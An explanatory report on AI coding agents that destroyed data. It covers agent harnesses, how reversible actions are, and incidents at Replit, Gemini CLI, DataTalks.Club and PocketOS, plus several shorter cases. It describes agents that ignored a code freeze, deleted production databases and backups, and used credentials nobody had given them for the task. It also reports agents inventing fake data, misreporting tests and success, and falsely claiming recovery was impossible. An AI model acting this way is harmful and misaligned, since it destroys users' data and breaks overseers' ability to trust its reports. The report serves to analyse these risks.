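# When AI coding agents destroy data, and what that means for learning by deployment

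## What is a coding agent, and when can its mistakes be undone?

An AI coding agent is a language model that runs commands and edits files in a loop to finish a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A chatbot asked about a bug suggests a fix, which the programmer can use or ignore, while a coding agent opens the files, changes them, runs the tests and, if it has the access, updates the database and puts the result online. Agents sometimes destroy something in the process. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a browser-based programming service, deleted a user's live database, and other users and companies have reported losses since. How serious such a mistake is depends largely on whether anyone can restore what was lost.

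### From text to action

A language model by itself produces only text. The harness, which is the software around the model, carries out the commands in that text and enforces limits on them. Bolin (2026), who works on Codex at OpenAI, describes how its harness does this in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the current folder, and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to carry out one action, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back so the model can use the result in its next reply. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

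The agent has already acted by the time the user reads its closing message. Bolin observes that the agent's output is "not limited to the assistant message", since tool calls change the machine as they run. The closing message is text generated by the model, so a sentence such as "I added the file" doesn't prove that the file is on the disk.

What the agent can damage depends on what its commands can reach. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the project's files, files elsewhere if the user permits it, and the terminal, which it describes as "Any command you could run". A programmer's terminal often holds credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that let whoever holds them act on a system) for the company's code, its cloud provider and sometimes its live database. When a server receives a valid key, it is hard to tell whether a person or an agent sent it. Engineers call everything an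 action or credential can damage its blast radius, so an agent that runs with a senior programmer's credentials has the same blast radius as that programmer.

It may also pick up credentials that the user didn't intend it to use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log in which an agent hit a login error partway through a job and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other keys. The harness can prevent some of this by asking the user to approve each action, or by confining the agent to a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. A sandbox may not cover every tool, though. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the sandbox applies to the built-in shell tool but not to tools that users connect from outside.

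### Where the data lives, and where the copies are

Software teams normally run several copies of a system. Production is the live copy, which holds customers' real data. Staging is kept as close to production as practical, and changes get their final test there. Development is where programmers work, often on a laptop with made-up data. A command that would set a programmer back an afternoon in development can destroy a business's records in production, and often only an address or a key in a settings file determines which copy the command reaches. Anthropic reports that one of its agents attempted migrations, which are scripts that alter a database's structure, against a production database. The company also describes a typical honest mistake, in which an agent treats a shared resource as one set aside for tests.

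A backup is a copy of data that a team keeps in case it needs to restore the original. It protects against a destructive action only if that action cannot also destroy the copy. A backup in the same cloud account, under the same key, helps when a disk fails but offers little protection from an agent that holds the key.

Programmers also use version control systems, the most common of which is Git. Git records snapshots of a project's files, called commits, and lets programmers return to any earlier one. It works very well for source code, but it is easy to mistake for a backup. Git records changes only when someone commits them, and in most projects it doesn't record the contents of the database. The local history is also stored in a hidden folder inside the project, so a command that deletes the project folder deletes the history too.

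Sending the history to a server such as GitHub is much safer than keeping only a local copy, but the agent often has access to the server too. At Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work within a project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. The company's rules for blocking dangerous commands list force-pushing, which overwrites the remote history with the local one, as a cause of irreversible loss. That is cautious, since a colleague's machine may still have the old commits, but it is about right for someone who works alone.

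### Learning by release

OpenAI uses the term iterative deployment for releasing AI systems in steps, watching what goes wrong and correcting it before the next step. The idea goes back to 2019, when the company released its text generator GPT-2 one size at a time and, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), used findings from the smaller versions to guide decisions about the larger ones. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) still used the term "continuous iteration", but in November of that year the company presented ChatGPT as the latest step in its "iterative deployment". It has since made iterative deployment a principle in *How we think about safety and alignment*.

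OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the aim of learning by deployment as minimising "one shot to get it right" scenarios by learning from weaker systems while the stakes are fairly low. This improves the next version, but a person whose data the current version has deleted needs the deletion itself to be reversible.

### How reversible is an action?

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions by whether they can be undone, using four classes adapted from database theory. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no inverse, but a further step can leave an acceptable result, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee. Irreversible actions, such as settling a payment or deleting unique data without a backup, have no remedy or only a prohibitively expensive one.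 The paper proves that once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user wants, no algorithm can fully satisfy the user, so even a very capable agent can't make up for a missing copy of the data. The proof is close to a restatement of the definitions, and it concerns only repair, since a better model might not take the action in the first place.

One difficulty with the scheme is that an action's class depends more on the situation than on the command. Zhai and colleagues give creating and deleting a file as a reversible pair, but this holds in only one direction. Deleting a file the agent has just created restores the earlier state, whereas creating a file with the same name does not bring back a month of deleted notes.

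Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, come closer to a usable test. They say an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, whoever restores it already has the authority to write it back without someone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Their paper is a preprint from a small firm evaluating its own classification tool, so its percentages deserve little weight. Its small experiments are more useful. In one, they closed and reopened browser tabs that held unsaved drafts in a plain text box. The drafts came back in their Chromium and Firefox set-ups but not in their Safari one. Sufi also reviewed the tool's labels for 148 actions, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and agreed with only 75 of them. The disagreements were partly about whether an outsider might have seen the change and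 who would be able to carry out the recovery.

An owner who has just lost data needs to know whether a copy survived, how long restoring it will take, and what happened in the meantime that restoring it can't change. The formal schemes cover the first question well and the second less fully. Waghmare and Sufi ask whether there is a known limit to what recovery requires, but that limit could be ten minutes or three days, and a business that could survive ten minutes might not survive three days.

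Restoring can also do damage, which complicates the third question. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had a second writer change it afterwards, and then put back the saved original. The second writer's work was lost in all eight trials. A merge that compared the versions kept the later work when it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged for a person to resolve when both edits were on the same line. The same kind of loss happened in a database, where removing a table the agent had created also removed a row someone had since added to it. A check that only compared the restored database with the original would have passed, because the two matched.

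### From a wrong answer to a leaked secret

The mildest case is a wrong answer in a chat window. Nothing outside the conversation has changed, so there is nothing to restore, and the user can ask again.

An edit to a file under version control is nearly as mild. If the earlier version is in a commit, the programmer can restore it in seconds, and nobody else will have acted on the change unless the programmer has shared or published it. In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model decides in place of the user whether an action may run. Anthropic lets edits inside the project folder run without a check because programmers can review them in version control.

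Claude Code saves a checkpoint, a state to which the user can return, before it edits a file. But Anthropic states that checkpoints cannot cover databases, deployments or other remote systems. According to its developer documentation (in Japanese, *checkpointing でファイル変更を巻き戻す*), they also miss changes made through shell commands, which are the usual way to delete a folder. In a guide to the feature, Anthropic says that checkpoints are "not a replacement for version control".

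Git's own undo can also remove the wrong commit. Waghmare and Sufi found that when a colleague had committed something after the agent, the usual command for undoing the last commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, in which the rollback screen marks the steps the system cannot reverse so that users do not fall for an "illusion of complete reversibility".

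The next case is a deletion where an independent backup exists. Suppose a shop copies its database every night at two to an account the agent has no key to, and the agent deletes the original at four in the afternoon. The copy survives, but the shop is shut until someone notices the loss, finds the backup, loads it and checks it. The backup also lacks fourteen hours of orders. Staff may rebuild some of them from payment records, but restoring the data won't recover sales to customers who gave up and bought elsewhere.

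PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, did not have that protection on 24 April 2026. According to founder Jer Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and the backups in nine seconds with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Bookings and recent signups disappeared, and some rental firms had no record of the drivers who came to pick up a car.

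Once a deletion has reached the backups, recovery depends on whether someone else happens to have a copy, such as a provider with its own snapshots or a programmer with an old export on a laptop. Waghmare and Sufi put recovery that needs an outside party in their second-worst class. That seems fair, since the owner may get the data back but can't count on it. Losing a project folder together with its local Git history is the same kind of accident on a smaller scale.

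A backup can't undo sending an email or disclosing a secret, because the original is intact and the harm comes from the copy someone else now has. Researchers classify such actions differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, and Waghmare and Sufi place any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in their worst class, even if the sender can delete the message later.

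How well a mistaken message can be repaired depends largely on its content. A correction is good enough for a wrong meeting time, but it does nothing about a customer list sent to a competitor. An owner who learns that a key has leaked, as when an agent at Anthropic uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, can cancel it and issue another. This keeps out later intruders but doesn't reverse anything an earlier one did. A leaked medical history can't be replaced in this way.

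The line between words and actions is not firm, since an email is also text. By 2022, OpenAI had caught people using GPT-3 for spam that promoted dubious medical products. A reader who takes such a product instead of getting treatment may suffer harm that correcting the text can't undo, and a wrong dose in a chat answer could do the same. The practical difference is that a person usually reads the text, and can reject it, before any harm follows, whereas a harness may run a tool call before anyone has read it.

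## What happened in the Replit and Gemini CLI cases of July 2025?

Two incidents in July 2025 brought data loss by coding agents into the news. Replit's agent deleted the database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. A few days later, Gemini CLI, Google's open-source command-line agent, reportedly destroyed a folder of files belonging to the product manager Anuraag Gupta. Most of what outsiders know comes from Lemkin's posts on X as he worked and from the account and session log that Gupta published.

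### Lemkin's nine days on Replit

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell subscription software. He was trying out vibe coding, in which a person describes an app in plain language and an agent writes the code. His Day 1 was 10 July, since TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* gives 13 July as his Day 4. Gizmodo dates his first posts to 11 July. According to The Stack, Replit's agent was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

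Lemkin loved Replit at first. On Day 5 he called it more addictive than any video game, in a post that PCMag quotes on Gondola, and on Day 7 he was still praising it in similar terms. CPO Magazine reports that he ran up $607 in usage charges over about a week, including $200 in a single day, on top of a subscription. He estimated that the project would cost about $8,000 a month at that rate.

A few days before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent had built a "parallel, fake algo" without telling him, so that the app would seem to work. Gizmodo reports that on Day 7 the agent called its own behaviour "lazy and deceptive" and apologised for doing something he had explicitly told it not to do. On 17 July, Day 8, he wrote that it had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a unit test (an automatic check on one small part of a program).

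Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. A company can enforce a freeze by revoking people's permission to make changes, but Lemkin's freeze consisted only of instructions typed to the agent. According to SaaStr, Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce. Lemkin said the agent constantly ignored the freezes.

### The deletion and the rollback

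Lemkin's "Vibe Coding Day 9" post, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, is dated 18 July and describes the previous day. By the end of that day, he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages. Then, he wrote, "it deleted our production database." That puts the deletion on 17 July, although the article itself gives the 18th.

He seems to have found out when he came back to the project. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a message in which the agent told him that the system had worked when he last logged in but that the database now "appears empty". When questioned, the agent said it had run commands without authorisation during the freeze. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent said it had "panicked" at empty query results and had destroyed months of work in seconds. When asked, it rated the severity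 of its mistake 95 out of 100, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*. SaaStr counts the losses as 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The agent's confession is poor evidence of what happened. In one message it said it had deleted "the entire codebase", but it had deleted the database, and ITPro repeated the error in its own summary. The agent's claim to have destroyed "months of work" seems doubtful because the app was eight days old, though the contact records may have been older. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell which command emptied the database or what task the agent was working on at the time.

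The agent could reach the data because Replit apps at the time used a single database for development and for live customer data. "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database", SaaStr writes, partly blaming itself. Ordinary development work could therefore affect live records, without the agent having to find a stray credential or break out of anything. The Stack doubts that "production" is the right word for a quickly built personal project. That is a fair point about the stakes, since the app was still under construction, but it doesn't change how the accident happened.

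When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent wrongly replied that Replit's rollback did not cover databases, that recovery was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed every version. On 18 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked, in a message that LatestLY reproduces. Reports differ on who recovered the data. HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode* says that Replit reversed the damage, while Fortune says that Lemkin recovered the data manually. His own post is most consistent with him running Replit's rollback feature himself.

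Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, had already explained that a rollback returns an app's code and database to an earlier checkpoint. A rollback also discards everything done since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. Nobody has reported how much later work, if any, Lemkin lost this way.

SaaStr says that the agent's false answer "nearly prevented data recovery". A copy of the data had survived, but Lemkin could easily have believed the agent and started rebuilding the records by hand. He later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statement if he had known better how often AI systems "lie". "Lie" may be the wrong word, since Fortune reports that Lemkin allowed that the agent might have either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed.

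### The 4,000 invented users and the eleven warnings

Many retellings include two numbers and often connect both to the deletion. Leo's Lightbulbs, a newsletter, reports that the agent ignored eleven explicit "don't touch prod" commands, wiped the database, and then invented about 4,000 fake user accounts to hide the damage. SFist (2025) also describes the made-up reports and user data as an attempt to cover up the deletion.

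The order of Lemkin's posts suggests that the agent did not invent the data to cover up the deletion. TechTarget places his complaint about fake data, which concerned "bugs and issues" in the app, before his posts about the deletion. The fake algorithm came earlier still. The 4,000 records fit this pattern of an agent inventing data to make an app appear to work, although the posts that these outlets quote do not give the hour at which the agent made them. The agent also reported that the database "appears empty", which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to disguise the loss with thousands of invented users.

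SaaStr does accuse the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, so the press did not entirely invent the charge. But the falsehood SaaStr goes on to describe is the agent's claim about rollback, which was serious and could arguably have done more harm than the fake users.

SaaStr mentions the eleven warnings in its section on the code freeze, where it says the agent kept making unauthorised code changes despite repeated instructions, "including eleven separate warnings in ALL CAPS". On this account the warnings were about changing code, and SaaStr covers the database under a separate heading. SaaStr is Lemkin's own organisation, so its version deserves more weight than a newsletter's paraphrase, although it too is a summary written afterwards.

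None of this excuses the deletion. The agent's messages refer to a "code and action freeze", which would cover deleting data, and Fortune reports that the agent admitted violating an instruction not to proceed without human approval. The record supports the claim that the agent deleted data against explicit instructions, but not the claim that it was told eleven times to leave the production database alone.

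### What Masad promised

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on X on Sunday 20 July. He confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this "Unacceptable and should never be possible". In that reply and the days around it, he and the company committed to the following:

- Separate databases for development and production, created automatically. Masad said the team had begun rolling this out over the weekend, and HackerNoon reports that it arrived on the Monday. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* soon described the split as standard for all new apps. For existing apps, SaaStr says, Replit promised to make the change itself.
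- Staging environments, which were still in the works.
- One-click restoration of a whole project from backups. This was mostly a reminder, since restoring from a checkpoint was what Lemkin had already done, but Fortune also lists improvements to the rollback system.
- Better information for the agent. TechTarget quotes Masad's explanation that it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Replit (2025) announced on 1 August that the agent now had access to the company's documentation, together with a redesigned database pane that makes it easier to tell the development database from the production one.
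- A planning or chat-only mode, in which a user could discuss the project without the agent changing anything. This was Masad's answer to what he called the "code freeze" pain, and it was still only a promise when HackerNoon wrote about it.
- A refund for Lemkin and a postmortem, which CPO Magazine reports.

The database split addresses the accident most directly, because an agent confined to the development copy can't empty the live one, even if it misreads an instruction. This report returns later to how well Replit's protections work in practice. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but noted that it would not truly enforce a freeze. The mode prevents unwanted changes while it is on, but once the agent goes back to work, an instruction like "don't change this page" is again only text in its prompt, with nothing to enforce it.

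Lemkin was fairly forgiving. SFist reports that he kept using Replit after what he called "mega improvements", and he told Fortune that vibe-coded apps would reach commercial quality but were "not quite there today".

### Gupta's missing folder

Gupta works at the cybersecurity firm Cyware and describes himself as a curious product manager, not a developer. He posted about the incident on GitHub, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates it to 21 July. Mashable contacted him through an X profile that matched the GitHub account, and the person who answered confirmed writing the post (*Google Gemini deletes user's code*, 2025). This establishes who wrote the post, though some of its details could still be wrong.

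The user asked Gemini CLI to move the files from his earlier coding experiments with Anthropic's Claude into a new folder. The agent ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, but the command failed. The agent carried on as if the folder existed, ran commands to move the files into it, and reported success.

According to LatestLY, Gupta then checked the desktop, the file manager and the path for the folder and found nothing. The original folder was now empty too. He asked Gemini to put the files back, and it tried to move them out of the folder that had never existed, which also failed.

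The agent then wrote the message that made the case famous, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." In the rest of the message, which a reader quoted in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, the agent wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", that it had misread the moves as successful, and that the files had gone to "an unknown location". It added that security limits prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If so, the agent could send files out of the folder but could not look for them afterwards.

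The word "likely" in that message indicates that the agent was guessing. One commenter argued that asking a language model why it did something only yields a plausible story. Another replied that the model can at least reread the session log, which may be too long for a person to go through. Both points seem right, and they are a reason to rely on the log rather than the agent's apology.

### How three moves can leave one file

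Gupta's explanation differs from the agent's. According to the AI Incident Database, he concluded that every file except the last was overwritten, rather than moved to an unknown location.

When the destination is an existing folder, the Windows `move` command puts the file inside it. If nothing of that name exists, the command renames the file to the destination name. It succeeds either way, so the user gets no error message.

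Suppose an agent tries to move `app.py`, `notes.txt` and `logo.png` from a project folder to a folder called `new` one level up, running one command for each file.

| Command | If the folder `new` exists | If it does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| `move app.py ..\new` | `new` contains `app.py` | A file called `new` holds the contents of `app.py` |
| `move notes.txt ..\new` | `new` contains `app.py` and `notes.txt` | The file `new` holds the contents of `notes.txt`; those of `app.py` are gone |
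| `move logo.png ..\new` | `new` contains all three files | The file `new` holds the contents of `logo.png`; those of `notes.txt` are gone |

In the right-hand column, the project folder ends up empty, and the only file left is a picture one level up, with no file extension. A person looking for a folder could easily miss it. An attempt to bring back `..\new\app.py` fails because `new` isn't a folder. Checking the destination once, before the first move or just after it, would have revealed the problem while all three files still existed.

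Commenters on Hacker News quoted Gupta's caveat that he had almost no knowledge of how the Windows command line works and had written the explanation with the help of AI. The renaming rule is ordinary Windows behaviour, so the caveat matters mainly for whether this is what happened on his machine. The explanation also requires that Windows replaced each file without asking for confirmation, which depends on how the command is run. It is the best explanation available, and it accounts for the empty project folder, the missing destination and the failed restore.

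### What Google answered

Google had not responded by the time Mashable published its report, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. ITPro later described Gupta's GitHub post as deleted but did not say who had removed it.

The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) gives a different impression because it mentions urgent patches from Google. But it is an AI-generated summary that combines Gupta's loss with a separate security problem, in which weak command checks could let someone extract a user's data unnoticed. Patches for that problem would not be a reply to Gupta, and they might not stop an agent from moving files into a folder that doesn't exist.

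Gupta concluded that he was ready to pay for Claude, which he hoped would not delete his files. Several people on Hacker News warned him that it might. One said that Claude had deleted an entire source file when asked to remove a single function. Another said that it had deleted a directory of database code to redo a task already marked as finished. These are anecdotes from a self-selected group, but they suggest that the problem is not limited to Google.

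### One loss reversed, one apparently permanent

Vanlightly, an engineer who compared the two cases, notes that neither agent could repair what it had broken. Lemkin got his records back within about a day because Replit had stored checkpoints that the deletion did not reach. Reports of Gupta's case mention no such copy. If each move did overwrite the file before it, only the last file survived, under the name meant for the folder.

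Neither man could have told from the agent's messages whether his data was recoverable. Both agents said, in similarly abject language, that the loss was permanent. Replit's agent was wrong, and Gemini was probably right about all but one of the files. Lemkin discovered the error only because he tried the rollback anyway.

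## What has happened since, and how much was lost for good?

Reports of coding agents destroying data have continued since July 2025. Most owners whose files were also stored with a cloud provider recovered them within two days, sometimes from copies they didn't know existed. Most people who lost files stored only on their own computer have not reported recovering them.

### A missing state file at DataTalks.Club

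Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he lost the live database behind its course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* is his unusually detailed account of the accident.

The accident involved Terraform, a program that sets up cloud services from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the real servers, networks and databases it manages. If the state file is missing, Terraform plans to build everything as if nothing existed yet. The command `terraform destroy` deletes whatever the state file lists.

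Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code had advised him to keep the two separate. He had changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one, so the agent's Terraform run began building a second copy of everything. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but it had already created some duplicates.

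Grigorev asked the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it so the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, so Terraform's list now described the real course platform.

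The agent then wrote that it couldn't finish the job with the command-line tool and would run `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created the resources and removing them that way would be "cleaner and simpler". That argument would have been reasonable with the state file the agent had just replaced. Grigorev found it logical and let the command run, which removed the database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers.

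The deletion also removed the backups. AWS had taken a snapshot of the database every night, but the console now showed none. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and a support engineer confirmed that the request was to delete the database and every snapshot. AWS still found one snapshot on its side that he couldn't see. The platform was back roughly 23 hours after the deletion, with 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers.

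If AWS restored the snapshot from 2 a.m. that day, anything students submitted during the next 21 hours would be missing. Grigorev mentions no such gap and writes that all the homework assignments were visible, so any loss was probably small. It could have been much worse, because the recovery plan he worked out while waiting covered only the course then running, not the older ones.

He calls the incident "my fault", because he had delegated Terraform to the agent and relied on backups he had never fully tested. That is mostly fair, and he did see the agent announce the destroy command. But he had asked it to compare the old folder with the new resources and hadn't asked it to swap the state files. The swap turned a cleanup of duplicates into the deletion of the live system.

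### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The deletion at PocketOS, Jer Crane's car rental software company, happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, posted the next day, explains how the agent was able to delete the production database.

Cursor was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at the cloud provider Railway. To do that it needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that nobody there knew it could also delete storage.

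The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway's system did so without asking for confirmation. The volume held production data and its own backups, which Railway stored in the same place. The newest other backup PocketOS could find was three months old.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume, and had violated every principle it was given. As in the Replit case, the model produced this text afterwards, though here the deletion request itself confirms the main point. It is less clear whether the agent broke the letter of its rules. The one it quotes at length forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them, and deleting a storage volume isn't a Git command. The other, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", is a general warning.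 So the agent broke the spirit of its rules, and nobody had asked it to delete anything, but Crane's account doesn't show that anyone had told it to leave this database alone.

Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS loaded the three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and email confirmations. Some newer customers no longer existed in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

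### What Railway got back

Many reports end there. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". Live Science lists the missing reservations and signups but doesn't mention a recovery. Both match Crane's first post, which he wrote before Railway had found a usable copy.

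On Sunday 26 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Crane credited Cooper with restoring it within 30 minutes of finding out, and Cooper confirmed to ABC that it took 30 minutes once the two had connected. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full".

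Crane had just contacted lawyers and was advising other customers to reconsider Railway, so his agreement that the data came back settles the main question. But the claim that all of it came back is Railway's. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) says that Railway found a more recent backup than the three-month-old one, but nobody has published when Railway made it. Bookings that arrived between that backup and the deletion could be missing, and PocketOS may have had to merge in whatever its customers entered over the weekend. The permanent loss was probably a few hours of records at most.

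The 30 minutes began when Cooper and Crane made contact, by which time PocketOS had been without its current data for about two days.

Railway and Crane still disagree about how the deletion became possible. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project, and says that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Crane's description seems to fit the token he was given but not all Railway tokens.

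Crane is right that the backups customers could see disappeared with the volume, as Railway's documentation had warned. Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups in another location, for events such as a data centre failure. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

### The same request, eleven days earlier

Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway's support staff knew how that interface behaved, although Cooper and Abdelwahab's description of it as a "legacy endpoint" makes it sound overlooked.

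On 13 April 2026 another customer deleted the wrong volume through the same interface while trying to fix a database that wouldn't start. The volume held production data, according to the customer's post on Railway's help forum, *PostgreSQL Volume lost* (2026), which doesn't mention an AI agent. The customer asked whether Railway had any backup from before the deletion. In a second thread, *Postgres volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that such a deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

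This is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not a customer has set up any. The employee may not have known about them, or Railway may have been unwilling to search them for a single request. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the end of April, which may well have helped him get a different answer.

A person made the same mistake with the same request and got the same result, which also weakens the idea that PocketOS's loss was mainly about AI. The agent did add to the problem by looking for a key that nobody had given it for the job.

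### 48,218 files through 614 side doors

In September 2026 a developer whom the agent called Craig posted on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted most of his working files. He had given it eleven repair jobs on software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told it to copy the relevant files, repair the copies, and leave the working originals alone.

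Ten jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy of the project, which he called a mirror, and that meant clearing out the old mirror first. The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look normal but lead to another place on the disk. These junctions led to the developer's live files, so anything that opened one and deleted what it found there would delete the originals.

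Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* describes the mechanism most precisely. The agent wrote its own Python cleanup script and designed it not to follow symbolic links, a more familiar kind of pointer than junctions. Windows treats junctions differently, so the script followed them and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of them live. The agent had anticipated this sort of accident but guarded against the wrong kind of link, so it is hard to call the case disobedience, even though the developer had forbidden exactly this result.

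The agent noticed the damage itself and wrote, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

The deletion also reached the project's Git history. Git stores the contents of files as objects in a hidden folder and keeps a separate index, a list of file names that points to those objects. The script removed the objects along with the records of branches and past changes. The index survived and still listed 7,221 paths, but the objects it pointed to were gone.

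Commenters on Reddit mostly blamed the developer for not pushing his work to a server such as GitHub. TechRadar quotes a bot's summary of the thread that called this a "major skill issue". Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) makes the more useful point that a local repository is not an independent backup.

The advice about GitHub is good but may not have been enough here. The Git index listed 7,221 paths, but the script deleted 48,218 live files. Some of those were probably Git's own object files, but much of what the developer lost seems never to have been in Git. Research projects often keep large data files out of version control. If his did, a remote copy of the repository would have saved the code but not the data.

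Nobody has independently established how much the developer recovered. Commenters suggested file recovery software and Shadow Copy, a Windows feature that keeps older versions of files, but DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* notes that no firm figure has emerged. The case rests on one Reddit post, which has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* uses "allegedly" in its headline. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and other reports are retellings, so they add no evidence. The technical details do fit together, though, and would be oddly specific to invent.

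### Five shorter cases

In December 2025 a Mac user reported that Claude Code had deleted his home folder while cleaning up packages in an old project. A copy of the Reddit post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, includes the command, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home folder. Claude identified the command as the cause when the user showed it the log. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* says that the user lost years of project files and family photos, and that recovery failed because the drive had already erased the freed space. Docker sells tools for isolating software, so it has an interest in such stories. A commenter on tamnd's Hacker News submission of the post, *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, brought up the setting that lets Claude Code run commands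 without asking. The copied post doesn't say whether the user had it on.

At about the same time, a user of Google Antigravity, a programming environment built around agents, asked it to clear a project's cache, which holds temporary files that a program can recreate. He reported that the agent ran the delete command on his whole D: drive instead of the project folder. He was using a mode that let the agent run commands without asking him, and he said that recovery software could not restore his images and videos.

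AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, went down for 13 hours in one region in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people at Amazon, that engineers had let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon called this user error, saying that someone had misconfigured the access permissions and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. Neither the newspaper nor Amazon has described any loss of customer data.

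According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, an AI agent reportedly deleted the edit of an entire television show in October 2026, weeks before release, so the show couldn't air. The broadcaster, Sweden's TV4, reportedly blames human error. An edit is the record of how the raw footage fits together, so editors who still have the footage can redo it, given time. The reports don't specify what the agent's task was or whether anything survived.

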